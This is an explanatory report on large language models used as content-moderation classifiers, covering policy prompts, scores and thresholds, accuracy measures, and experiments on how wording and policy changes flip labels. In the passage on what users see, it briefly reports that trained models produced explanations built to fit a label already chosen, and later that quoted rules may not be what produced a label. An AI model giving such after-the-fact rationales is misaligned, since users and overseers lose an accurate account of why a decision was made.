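# Large language models as content classifiers on online platforms: how instructions shape labels, and how outsiders can audit them

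## How a language model labels a post

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images and advertisements may stay on an online platform, and acting on those decisions. Large platforms receive far more material than people could read, so software does much of the sorting. For years that software was mostly a classifier, a statistical model that takes in a post and returns a label such as "spam" or "hate speech". Platforms are now using large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for part of this work. The platform writes a rule in ordinary language, gives it to the model with a post, and asks whether the post breaks the rule.

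*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (Oversight Board, 2026) reports that Meta and other technology companies are moving toward using LLMs in content moderation. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and Meta (2026) had announced its own plans in March. Reddit has given its volunteer moderators Rules Hub, which uses an LLM to judge whether a post goes against the intent of a community's written rule. Rules Hub was being tested in over 700 communities, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Reddit's older tool, Automod, usually looks for specific words and patterns (Horne, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, 2026).

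### Two ways of turning a rule into labels

In the older pipeline, a classifier learns from posts labeled under a written policy and never receives the policy text itself. As *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the policy team turns its rules into guidelines, which human annotators use to label a large number of posts. Engineers then train the classifier on those posts, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until its output matches the annotators' labels as closely as possible. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of two freely downloadable moderation models, describes this training as a kind of inference that finds whatever the unsafe examples have in common and whatever distinguishes them from the safe ones.

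This makes a rule slow to change. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), researchers at Meta, describe how long labelling takes in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. Policy staff first label a few hundred posts to set the standard. Training expert reviewers to that standard takes a couple of months, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week, and each round of corrections adds several weeks. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), also at Meta, report in *Summarize, Judge, Refine* that retraining after a policy change takes weeks of data collection, labelling and training. The existing labels record the old rule, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling them is often impractical.

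A post's label depends on both its content and the policy applied to it. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, all from the domain of hostility between men and women. A policy change altered the labels of 10,000 posts, although the posts themselves stayed the same. The researchers designed the set to test adaptation to new rules, so this one-in-five share is not an estimate of how many labels an ordinary policy revision would change.

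The alternative uses a written policy instead of a large set of examples. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) describes its simplest form, in which the operator writes a policy document and gives it to the model as a prompt, along with the text to classify. Willner had run trust and safety at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti had led the civic integrity product team at Facebook. Palla and colleagues later named the method policy-as-prompt. To change the rule, the operator edits the document, and the model applies the new version to the next post.

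A badly chosen phrase in a prompt affects how the model judges every post, whereas thousands of labelled examples average out an annotator's occasional misreading. Palla and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's layout and style, with almost no change to the rule's meaning, can shift the results. A trained classifier with fixed weights returns the same score for the same post every time, but Lu and colleagues point out that an LLM may judge a borderline post differently on two runs with an identical prompt. Trained classifiers are also still often more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that those trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its own policy-reading models, which are also slow and expensive to run.

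Some systems combine the two approaches. Willner and Chakrabarti judged the general-purpose models of early 2024 too costly and too slow for live moderation, and hoped for models that specialised in interpreting policies. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of this kind, which applies whatever policy the operator supplies, whereas an ordinary classifier learns a single policy. The model runs on one consumer graphics card, and across seven areas of harm it matched or beat the frontier models they compared it with, at about 1% of their size. Liu and colleagues likewise trained their models on expert labels while keeping the policy in the prompt.

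When an operator both prompts and trains a model, part of the labeling rule is in the prompt and part is in the model's weights. The same is true of general-purpose models whose makers have trained them to avoid certain content. Anthropic warns in its moderation guide that its model Claude may flag explicit material on an adult website even when the prompt permits it. Someone who obtained the full prompt for such a system would therefore still be missing part of the rule.

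### What goes in and what comes out

Liu and colleagues treat the input as three pieces of text joined together: an instruction, a policy and the content. The model then gives each possible label a probability, which one can write as

P(label | instruction, policy, post)

where the vertical bar means "given". A post has no score of its own under this scheme. It has a score under one instruction and one policy, and a different score under others.

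The instruction sets the task and the form of the answer, and the policy text defines what counts as a violation. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a policy prompt in four parts: the instruction, definitions of the key terms, criteria for violating and for permitted content, and short examples close to the boundary. The operator puts the policy in the system prompt, which stays the same from post to post and which users normally do not see, and puts the post in a separate message. OpenAI suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for the policy and warns against vague words such as "usually". The order of the categories can also matter. Willner and Chakrabarti, working with the models of 2023 and early 2024, compared a policy document to a stack of sieves in which a post tends to stick in the first category that fits.

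The third slot often holds more than the post. Liu and colleagues' sample prompt has fields for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. If two people publish identical words on a platform that works this way, the model receives different inputs. The context may be there for good reason, since a link that is harmless from a long-standing member may be the fortieth copy posted by a spammer. But because of this context, an outsider who sees identical posts treated differently cannot conclude that the classifier is inconsistent.

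A language model generates text one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. If the prompt requires the answer to be only 0 or 1, the operator can use the probability of 1 as a score. The operator then labels a post as violating if its score is at or above a threshold, and permits it otherwise. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the desired balance between missed violations and wrongful flags on a separate batch of posts with known labels.

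When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its reasoning usually contains the verdict by the time it reaches the final token, so the label's probability comes out very close to 0 or 1 even when the case is hard. Liu and colleagues found that their scores bunched at the two ends, which means that moving the threshold changes few labels. One of their remedies is to run the model several times on the same input, with fresh reasoning each time, and average the scores. On one of their tasks, the benefit levelled off at about four runs.

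Some systems have no such score. One of OpenAI's sample output formats includes a confidence field with a value like "high", and Anthropic shows a prompt for rating risk from 0 to 3. The model generates these ratings as text, as it does the label. An operator who wants to know how often labels marked "high" are correct has to compare them with human labels.

### One post from start to finish

In an invented example, someone on a baking forum asks why their loaves come out flat. Another member replies, "Same thing happened to me for years. I made a short video course about it, first lesson is free," and adds a link.

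The reply may go through a smaller classifier before it reaches the LLM. To save money, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content that deserves a closer look, and sends only that content to the expensive model. Suppose the forum does the same, and the link is enough for the small classifier to flag the reply. If the classifier had not flagged it, the written policy would not have affected the outcome.

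The system prompt then tells the model to decide whether the post is spam and to answer with one digit. Suppose the forum adapted the policy text in the prompt from the sample spam policy in OpenAI's user guide, which defines unsolicited promotion as promotion without a request from the user or a relationship with them. The baker's reply looks much like both a stranger's plug for an online course, which the sample lists as likely spam, and a single promotion that fits its context, which the sample allows.

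The forum runs the model five times and gets scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02, 0.99 and 0.97. The model based the four high scores on the plug and the low one on the context. The average is 0.79, so the forum labels the reply "spam" if its threshold is 0.7 but permits it if the threshold is 0.8. If the forum had run the model only once, it might have gotten the 0.02.

Now the policy team adds a sentence: "A member may link to their own work once, if it answers a question somebody asked in the thread." The reply clearly fits this exception, so a model that follows its instructions should return a low score on every run. The label changes from "spam" to "permitted", even though the reply's text, author, model and threshold are the same.

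Anthropic's guide demonstrates such a change in label with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. When the prompt only lists unsafe categories, including "Specialized Advice", the model allows the comment "It's a great time to invest in gold!" When the prompt also defines each category, and the definition of specialised advice mentions guidance on investments, the model labels the same comment a violation. Yet the guide had earlier listed this comment as an example of what to allow. Whether the new label corrects a mistake or creates one depends on whether the operator's real rule is the definition or the earlier example, which cannot be determined from the label.

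After the model labels a post, ordinary code with hand-written checks determines what action to take. The code may check the answer's format, look up the author's record, or compare the link with a list of known scams. ROOST, which wrote the user guide with OpenAI, offers an open-source program called Osprey for this stage. Osprey applies fixed rules to each event, can call the LLM when a case is ambiguous, and triggers whatever action the operator has defined. It also logs which rule called the model and the policy category and rationale the model returned.

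On the baking forum, the check might queue a post labeled "spam" for human review if the account has had no violations for a year, but remove the post if the account is new. Reddit lets its moderators decide whether a post that triggers a rule is queued, filtered or removed, according to the company's description quoted by Social Media Today. Anthropic suggests blocking high-risk messages automatically and having people review users who send many medium-risk ones. The number of removals therefore depends on the thresholds and hand-written checks as well as on how the model interprets the policy.

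### Measuring how good the labels are

Testing a classifier means comparing its labels with a reference, usually the judgement of trained people. Suppose people read 100 posts and mark 20 as violating. The model also flags 20, and 12 posts are on both lists.

| | Model flags | Model permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say violating | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| People say permitted | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

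Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the policy, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Recall is the share of violating posts that the model flags, also 12 of 20. The two are equal only because the model flagged as many posts as the people did. Lowering the threshold flags more posts, so recall rises or stays the same, and precision usually falls.

Accuracy is the share of all posts on which the model and people agree. Here it is 12 plus 72, or 84%, only four percentage points above what a program would score by flagging nothing. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the model wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. This rate matters most to ordinary users who follow the rules.

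Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If the model had flagged 20 posts at random, it would have flagged about 4 of the 20 violating posts and left about 64 of the 80 permitted posts unflagged, for about 68 agreements in 100. The model's labels were right for 84 posts, 16 more than expected by chance. A perfect model would have labeled all 100 correctly, 32 more than expected by chance, so kappa is 16 divided by 32, or 0.5. The program that flags nothing gets a kappa of 0. Kappa compares two sets of labels without assuming that either is correct, so it can also measure agreement between two human reviewers, two prompts, or two runs of one model.

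All these figures except recall and the false-positive rate depend on how common violations are in the sample. If the same model labels 10,000 posts on a platform where 1 post in 100 breaks the rule, it catches 60 of the 100 violating posts and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 permitted ones. Accuracy rises to about 90%, but precision falls to under 6%, so about 94 of every 100 flagged posts are permitted. Kappa is below 0.1. Users can therefore learn very little from an accuracy figure unless the platform also publishes the share of posts that break the rule.

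### Who can see which part

The baker sees the least, and does not see the system prompt, the score or the threshold. The reply disappears, or it stays up but hardly anyone sees it, in which case the baker may not know that anything happened. In the European Union, the platform must give the user a statement of reasons. Some operators may also pass on an explanation the model wrote, as Anthropic recommends, though Liu and colleagues found that their models increasingly produced rationales built to fit the label during training.

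An outside researcher can collect many such cases, compare them with the platform's public rules, and publish test posts to see how the platform handles them. But if two nearly identical posts are treated differently, the researcher cannot tell why from the outcome alone. The model may have received different account details, or it may have given different answers on two runs. The operator may have edited the prompt in between. The small classifier may have stopped only one of the posts, or a hand-written check may have treated the two users differently. Only some of these causes would count as unfair.

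The operator holds the prompt, the scores, the threshold and the logs, and can run the same post again with one sentence of the policy changed, which nobody outside can do. Reddit gives some of this access to its volunteer moderators, who can preview a rule before they switch it on and read logs afterwards. Even full access does not always explain an error. Palla and colleagues observe that when a label is wrong, it is hard to say whether the cause is the wording of the policy, the model's interpretation of it, or an interaction between the two. They recommend a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it, because an operator that edits its prompt freely without one will soon be unable to reconstruct which rule it applied to an earlier post.

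The Oversight Board has had an early, confidential look at the deployment of Meta's LLM-based enforcement system, so at least one party besides the operator has had partial access so far. In October 2026, the Board was asking the public to recommend ways to test and audit such systems.

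## Experiments on wording and format

Outsiders cannot test a platform's own prompt, but anyone with access to a model can write a prompt and change one thing in it at a time. Several research groups have done this. They keep the posts the same, and the rule as nearly the same as possible, while varying the request's length, layout, and answer format. None of the prompts comes from a platform's live moderation system, so the results show how much wording can change a model's labels, but not how often it does so on any particular site.

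### Labels, scores and explanations

*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the early experiments, which is now mostly of historical interest. The experiment collected 362,928 answers from three 2023 models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Google's PaLM 2, and Falcon 7B, a small open model. The models labelled 3,480 social media comments as toxic or not, 2,210 film reviews by how positive they were, 1,675 pairs of tweets from rumour discussions by how the two tweets related to each other, and 1,301 news headlines by how they framed their subject.

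The researchers varied four features of the prompt: whether it defined the labels, whether it asked for a label or for a numerical score for each label, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was full length or cut to about half the words. These choices combine to make 16 prompts. The film reviews had only eight, because no definitions existed for that task.

Some answers were unusable because they named no valid label or gave scores that did not add up. Atreja and colleagues call the share of usable answers compliance. On the toxicity task, which has only two labels, ChatGPT and PaLM 2 complied more than 99% of the time under every variation. On tasks with more labels, compliance depended heavily on the form of the request. Falcon gave a usable answer on the tweets 72% of the time when asked for a label and 17% when asked for scores. Asking for scores instead of a label also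 lowered ChatGPT's compliance on the headlines from almost 100% to 88%. PaLM 2 often refused the headline task, and adding definitions cut its compliance from 40% to under 1%.

Unusable answers have since become rare. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared moderation models on the same test items, and only 2 of the 8,388 answers were unreadable, although most of the models were small and open.

The changes also affected accuracy. For the toxicity task, the table shows the percentage of usable answers that matched the human label before and after each change. Each figure is an average over all the prompts that share the feature.

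| Change to the prompt | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores instead of a label | 74 → 69 | 85 → 79 | 18 → 38 |
| Short version instead of full length | 73 → 69 | 85 → 78 | 32 → 24 |
| Definition added | 69 → 73 | 83 → 81 | 31 → 24 |
| Explanation requested | 71 → 71 | 83 → 81 | 32 → 23 |

These are modest changes, and the models were already poor at the task. Human raters had called 83% of the comments non-toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would have been more accurate than ChatGPT under every variation. The effects also did not carry over from one task to another. Short prompts made all three models worse on toxicity but better on film reviews. Adding a definition raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 4 points on toxicity and 15 on headlines, but it made PaLM 2 and Falcon worse on toxicity, one slightly and the other clearly.

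Asking for an explanation did not change ChatGPT's accuracy on toxicity but cut its accuracy on film reviews from 46% to 36%. The labels shifted much more than the accuracy did. ChatGPT called 20% of the reviews neutral without the request and 54% with it, so at least a third of the labels must have changed. Similarly, Falcon called 78% of the comments toxic without the request and 92% with it. The toxicity prompt told the model to put its answer on the first line and the explanation on the second. A model that followed this format chose the label before writing the explanation, so the request alone was enough to change the label.

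### One policy in several layouts

Palla and colleagues tested a task closer to moderation under a written policy than classifying toxicity datasets or film reviews. They worked with moderators from a large music platform to label 2,115 requests that users had typed to get a playlist made for them. They then gave GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, a list of policy categories with descriptions, and had it put each request in one category or mark it as not violating.

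The descriptions came in the original wording and in five rewrites. One changed the punctuation, one used sections and bullet points, one was concise, one was verbose, and one used the plain language a platform might write for human annotators. The structured version gave the highest accuracy and the verbose one the lowest. In another test, the researchers kept the wording the same but stored the policy as plain text or in one of three data formats (XML, YAML and JSON), and accuracy again differed.

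The concise version and the one with changed punctuation had almost the same accuracy, at 78.97% and 78.90% averaged over five runs. Yet each did better than the other on some categories, and they gave different labels to some of the same requests. The rewrites affected larger models less, but even the most capable models tested showed this pattern. In one case, two versions had almost the same overall accuracy, but the plain-language version was about five points more accurate on hate speech than the structured one.

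It is hard to rewrite a policy five times without changing its meaning, so some of the difference between versions may come from content. The original hate-speech text covers listed characteristics and others "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization", while the plain-language version ends the list with "other similar traits", which is arguably a broader rule. Palla and colleagues also say that they chose their model, prompts and policies for research and that these do not represent production systems, although the requests were real.

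### How equal accuracy can hide label flips

A label flip is a change in the label of an unchanged post. No matter how many labels flip, accuracy stays the same if equal numbers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

Suppose two prompts are each right on 85 of 100 posts, so that each gets 15 wrong. If both fail on the same 15 posts, and there are only two possible labels, the two prompts agree on everything. If they fail on 15 different posts each, they disagree on 30. In general, with two labels,

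flips = errors of prompt 1 + errors of prompt 2 − 2 × shared errors

which here gives anything from 0 to 30. If the errors fell independently of each other, the prompts would share about 2 and disagree on about 26. Real prompts probably share more than that, because a post that is hard under one wording tends to be hard under another. With more than two labels, both prompts can be wrong about a post in different ways, so the formula no longer holds exactly, but 30 remains the maximum.

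This could happen on the baking forum from the previous section. The policy team tidies the spam policy into bullet points, runs the new prompt on its 100 test posts, gets 85 right as before, and puts it into use. The new prompt may mislabel up to 15 posts that the old one labelled correctly, while correcting the same number of others. Those corrections don't help the people who wrote the newly mislabelled posts.

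*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where prompts of similar accuracy produce quite different answers to individual questions. The term is adapted from "predictive multiplicity", which statisticians use when equally accurate trained models disagree about particular cases. Palla and colleagues use the older term for their own result, but they don't report how many labels differed between prompts. An accuracy of about 79% on 2,115 requests means roughly 445 errors for each prompt, so the two similarly accurate versions could have disagreed on anywhere from almost none of the requests to about 890.

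As a check on the main results, Hu tested four small open models from the 2024 generation on three sets of about 200 items, each roughly half harmful and half benign. The models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it. Hu then swapped the letters and, in a separate test, reworded the instruction.

One set contained descriptions of everyday actions, and the model had to flag the immoral ones. With the original letters, the model OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable actions and missed 80% of the immoral ones. With the letters swapped, it wrongly flagged 73% and missed 2%. Its accuracy was around 60% both times, but at least 70% of its labels changed, nearly all from "leave" to "flag". The model seems to have favoured the letter B, which meant "leave" originally and "flag" after the swap.

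Rewording the instruction had a smaller effect than swapping the letters in most of Hu's comparisons, but the effect was sometimes large. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in a set built to look alarming, compared with 49% after the rewording and 33% after the swap. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, went only from 21% to 24% on the same items after the rewording. These are weak classifiers and Hu's sample is small, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that an accuracy figure could not have revealed OLMo's reversal.

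### Newer models and fuller instructions

Much of the evidence above comes from old or small models given short instructions. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested whether better models with better instructions still show the same sensitivity. They used four models released in February and March 2026: OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and Alibaba's open models Qwen 3.5 397B (397 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.5 9B (9 billion). They sent about 703,000 requests in two weeks.

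The texts were chat messages that people had written while playing games in economics experiments. In one task the model decided whether a statement was a promise or empty talk (1,494 statements). In the other two it judged how many steps of strategic reasoning a message showed, on a scale of 0 to 3 for a voting game (493 messages) and 0 to 5 for coordination games (851 messages). Each task had a codebook, the instructions written for human annotators, which included definitions, background and worked examples. The researchers removed greetings, payment details and software instructions from the codebooks and otherwise kept them nearly word for word.

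The table shows the percentage of correct labels under three prompts: a one-line description of the categories, the codebook without its examples, and the codebook with its examples.

| Model | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73 → 74 → 88 | 47 → 81 → 84 | 50 → 81 → 82 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 61 → 64 → 72 | 53 → 70 → 78 | 53 → 69 → 71 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 71 → 66 → 87 | 50 → 83 → 84 | 44 → 75 → 78 |
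| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64 → 63 → 79 | 53 → 71 → 83 | 39 → 64 → 68 |

The study's headline result, 82–88% agreement with people, fits GPT 5.4. The nano model reached only 71–78%. Detail made the most difference where the categories were technical, and hardly any on promises, a notion every model already has. There the gain came from the 21 worked examples. Spam and harassment are familiar notions too, so the promise task may be the better guide to moderation, but nobody has run this design on platform posts. (What models do when the content of a policy changes is the subject of the next section.)

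Surface changes affected accuracy much less. The researchers presented identical text in five layouts, from headed bullet lists to plain unformatted prose. With the one-line prompt, layout significantly changed Qwen 9B's accuracy in 6 of 12 comparisons, raising it in four and lowering it in two. With the codebook, no comparison showed a significant change. For GPT 5.4, the counts were 3 of 12 with the one-line prompt and 1 of 12 with the codebook. Translating the prompt into Turkish or German and back, which rewords it throughout, changed every model's accuracy by less than a point when the prompt contained no examples. GPT 5.4 did about as well with the raw codebook, which included payment instructions. Even with the full codebook, adding a sentence that named the kind of game raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by about 3 points in several comparisons. Telling the model to act as an expert had no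 significant effect on its own when the prompt included the codebook.

Letting the model reason before it answered was not a substitute for the codebook. With only the one-line prompt, reasoning raised GPT 5.4's score by 10 points on promises and 20 on the coordination games, but lowered it by 12 on the voting game. With the codebook, reasoning changed GPT 5.4's score by about a point or less on every task, though it still added 7 to 9 points on promises for the other three models.

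On this evidence, newer models are less sensitive in terms of accuracy if they are large and have detailed instructions. A recent release date is not enough, since the two Qwen models came out in the same month and the small one reacted to layout far more often than the large one when instructions lacked detail. This matters for moderation because operators have reason to prefer small models for their cost and speed.

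The evidence is weaker on how often individual labels flip, because the researchers used McNemar's test throughout. It compares the number of messages that only the first prompt gets right with the number that only the second gets right. If a new layout corrects 40 labels and spoils 40 others, the test shows no effect, although 80 messages have new labels. GPT 5.4 was right on 88% of the promise statements with the full codebook, and two layouts that both scored 88% could in principle disagree on 24 statements in 100, though the true number is probably far lower. "No significant effect of formatting" therefore means that the test found no significant difference in accuracy between layouts, while an author whose post is removed cares whether the layout changed the label on that post.

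Two other features of the design make it a favourable case, as Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge in part. Players in an experiment write within fixed rules about a narrow subject, so the researchers could describe the whole setting in the prompt, whereas a forum post may be about anything. The study also scored only messages on which both human annotators had agreed. This gives clear labels to score against, but it leaves out the ambiguous messages, whose labels seem most likely to change with the wording of the prompt.

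In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a current small model, on ordinary news comments and found that it tends to mistake addressing someone for attacking them. Among comments that human raters called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. Because replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, this error makes toxicity appear to rise with each level of reply, while the raters' labels show it falling slightly.

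On a sample of about 60,000 comments, the gap was about 1.2 percentage points per level when the prompt offered four answers from "very toxic" to "not toxic". It was 1.07 points when the order of the answers was reversed, and 0.91 with a plain yes/no question. Letting the model think at length before answering raised it to 2.07. Adding eight labelled examples slightly improved agreement with the raters, from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.27, but widened the gap by 0.29 points. An operator who chose between these prompts by agreement with human labels would have picked one that was worse for replies.

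Haiku did better when asked for a rating from 0 to 100 than when given the four answers. When Yue and Vance set the threshold so that the model flagged about as many comments as the raters did, kappa was 0.31, against 0.24 with the four answers, and the gap shrank to 0.39. Atreja and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores do worse than labels. The improvement with Haiku can't be attributed to the answer format alone, because the rating prompt also used a different definition of toxicity, and with the four answers Haiku had flagged three times as many comments as the raters. Still, asking for scores no longer seems to make results worse, as it did with the models of 2023.

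### Reruns and disagreement among people

If a label changes after a prompt is reworded, that is evidence about the wording only if rerunning the original prompt would have left the label unchanged. Even when an operator sets a model to always choose the most probable next token, rounding differences in the hardware can change the label in a close case. Çelebi and Penczynski cite earlier studies in which 2–12% of labels changed between runs of an identical prompt, depending on the model and the task. When Yue and Vance relabelled their sample in a later batch, 2.4% of Haiku's flags changed.

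A rewording that flips 3% of Haiku's labels therefore has little more effect than a rerun. OLMo's 70% and the shift of more than a third in ChatGPT's film review labels are far outside the range of rerun variation. For changes between these extremes, a study needs to report how many labels flip after a rewording and how many flip after a rerun, using the same model and posts, because accuracy alone doesn't provide either number.

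Human annotators also disagree, often more than models do. The two annotators of the promise task reached 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, before they settled their differences. If promises and empty talk had been equally common, that would mean they disagreed on about 26 statements in 100. Successive generations of GPT, given the same prompt, reached 0.89 to 0.91, or about 5 disagreements in 100 on the same assumption. Upgrading the model therefore changed far fewer labels than switching annotators would have.

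That comparison doesn't show how people react to a change in their instructions, which Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They made dozens of small changes to a set of labelling instructions and gave the resulting prompts to five open models. The models labelled 9,329 texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony or emotion, 100 times for each text and prompt. For offensiveness and emotion only, the researchers also gave ten of the prompts per task to paid annotators, with ten people labelling each text under each prompt. For every changed prompt, they measured how much the distribution of answers differed from the distribution under the original prompt, with 0 meaning no difference.

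Most of the human average of 0.32 is probably noise, so it doesn't show that people were more sensitive than the models, which averaged 0.22. Two samples of only ten answers tend to differ even when the instructions are the same. When the researchers changed only a conjunction, people still scored 0.31 on offensiveness, while the models scored between 0.03 and 0.10. The variation in scores from one change to another is more informative. On offensiveness, people stayed between 0.29 and 0.35 across all the changes, while the models ranged from 0.03 to 0.57. Reversing the order of the labels moved one model, Mixtral-8x7B, by 0.48.

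Li and colleagues conclude that misspellings and reversed label order affect people less than models, but they also found statistically significant effects in people, from reversed order in the offensiveness task and from a misspelt label in the emotion task. Changes to the answer options themselves, such as near-synonyms for the labels or a finer scale, had the strongest effect on both people and models. An operator that renames a category in its policy should expect some labels to change, whether a model or a team of reviewers applies the policy.

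## Experiments on the policy text: does the model apply the rule it is given?

The experiments in the previous section changed the wording but not the rule, so the labels should have stayed the same. When the rule changes, some labels should change too. For example, an operator who adds an exception for members' own links wants the label on the baker's reply to change from "spam" to "permitted", and a stranger's advertisement to stay flagged.

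### Keeping the post and changing the rule

In the basic test, a model labels the same post under two rules that call for opposite labels, and it passes only if it gets both right. A model can do quite well on ordinary test posts without using the supplied rule, by flagging whatever most policies forbid. On this test, such a model gives the same label under both rules, so it fails with 50% accuracy.

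*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models apply the policy they are given, using 265 images and 28 policies. Each policy combines kinds of risk, such as nudity or violence, with a setting, such as medical education or strict family protection. A medical policy might permit a photograph that a family policy blocks. To determine the correct labels, three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether anyone was undressed or the context was medical, and the researchers applied each policy to those facts by a fixed formula. The correct label for an image therefore differs between two prompts only when the rules differ. The Policy Shift Score, which runs from 0 to 100, gives a model credit only when it correctly changes its label in response to the change in rules.

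| Model | Accuracy (%) | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |

People who labelled the images without seeing the answers were right 89% of the time, so the policies are clear enough to apply. ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4, safety classifiers from Google and Meta, did about as well as a model that ignores the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only seven points better than such a model. Reasoning before answering raised the Policy Shift Score of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. Newer versions of the general models, such as Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, may do better.

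Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a similar test on text. They took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct label became "safe". The small general model Qwen3-4B gave the new label 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply supplied policies, did so only 36% of the time. Deleting the whole policy made all three models label nearly everything safe, so they responded to the presence of a policy but much less reliably to which rules it contained. Reordering the rules, which should change no labels, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

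The 64% may make Qwen3-4B look better than it is. Its F1 was only 27% with the full policy in place. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A model that misses many violations will often answer "safe" whatever the rules are.

Exceptions in a policy definition seem to make labels less consistent. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) compared definitions of hate speech by running each prompt three times on the same texts. The three answers usually matched, but generally less often when the definition contained an exception.

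### More of the policy, or past decisions instead

Operators seldom replace a rule with its opposite, but they often have to decide how much of a policy to put in the prompt and whether to include past decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of guidance on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's published categories, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

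The shortest instruction prompt listed each label with a brief description, 242 words in all. Longer ones added Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words), a detailed account of what each label covers and excludes (1,198 words), or both. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers reconstructed the detailed account, mainly from the documentation of Hive, the commercial classifier behind Bluesky's automatic labels. The example prompts contained the short label descriptions plus ten past decisions for each label and ten harmless posts.

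On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, adding detail roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best with both kinds of guidance, scoring 0.60 with the full instructions and 0.59 with examples. Only 2.7% of the posts were unsafe, so Gemini's two scores differ by about one wrongly flagged post. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 with the full instructions and 0.42 with examples, and Google's open model Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and 0.47. The two kinds of guidance differed more in speed and price. With examples, Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower, and the commercial models cost roughly three times as much. Even the best result is modest, since 45% of Gemini's flags under the full policy were wrong and it missed a third of the unsafe posts.

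Gemma 4 made the same decision to flag or not to flag at every level of policy detail for 95% of posts, and Qwen 3.5 did so for 96%. The remaining 4–5% is larger than the share of posts that are unsafe. Most random posts are harmless under any version of the policy, so a high rate of unchanged labels is weak evidence of how a model treats the posts the details were written for.

The models also had to quote the rules behind each decision on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Gemma 4 left half of the 177 rules unquoted, and Qwen 3.5 left 47% unquoted. Some of the unquoted rules are about topics such as financial scams and copyright, which the sampled labels do not cover, so the models may have been right to leave them out. The models quoted rules after choosing a label, so a quoted rule may not be the one that produced the label.

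In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) separated the effect of written rules from that of past decisions more clearly. They tested two models, Jev and Laya. Like an LLM, these models take ordinary text as input, but they return a choice with a probability instead of generating an answer. One test used Reddit comments and the rules of the community each came from, and another used sentences and Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. An answer was correct only if the model picked the exact rule broken, or "no rules broken" if none was. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models were given all the written rules, and when they were also given the five most similar posts already decided.

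| Test | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, six large communities | 52.7 → 65.1 | 38.1 → 36.7 |
| Reddit, full test set | 48.4 → 53.6 | 35.8 → 37.1 |
| Facebook hate-speech policies | 29.4 → 51.6 | 6.2 → 15.5 |

Half of the Reddit comments broke no rule, so a program that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. Given only the written rules, Jev scored below 50% on the full test set. Adding past decisions raised its score by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points on the three tests.

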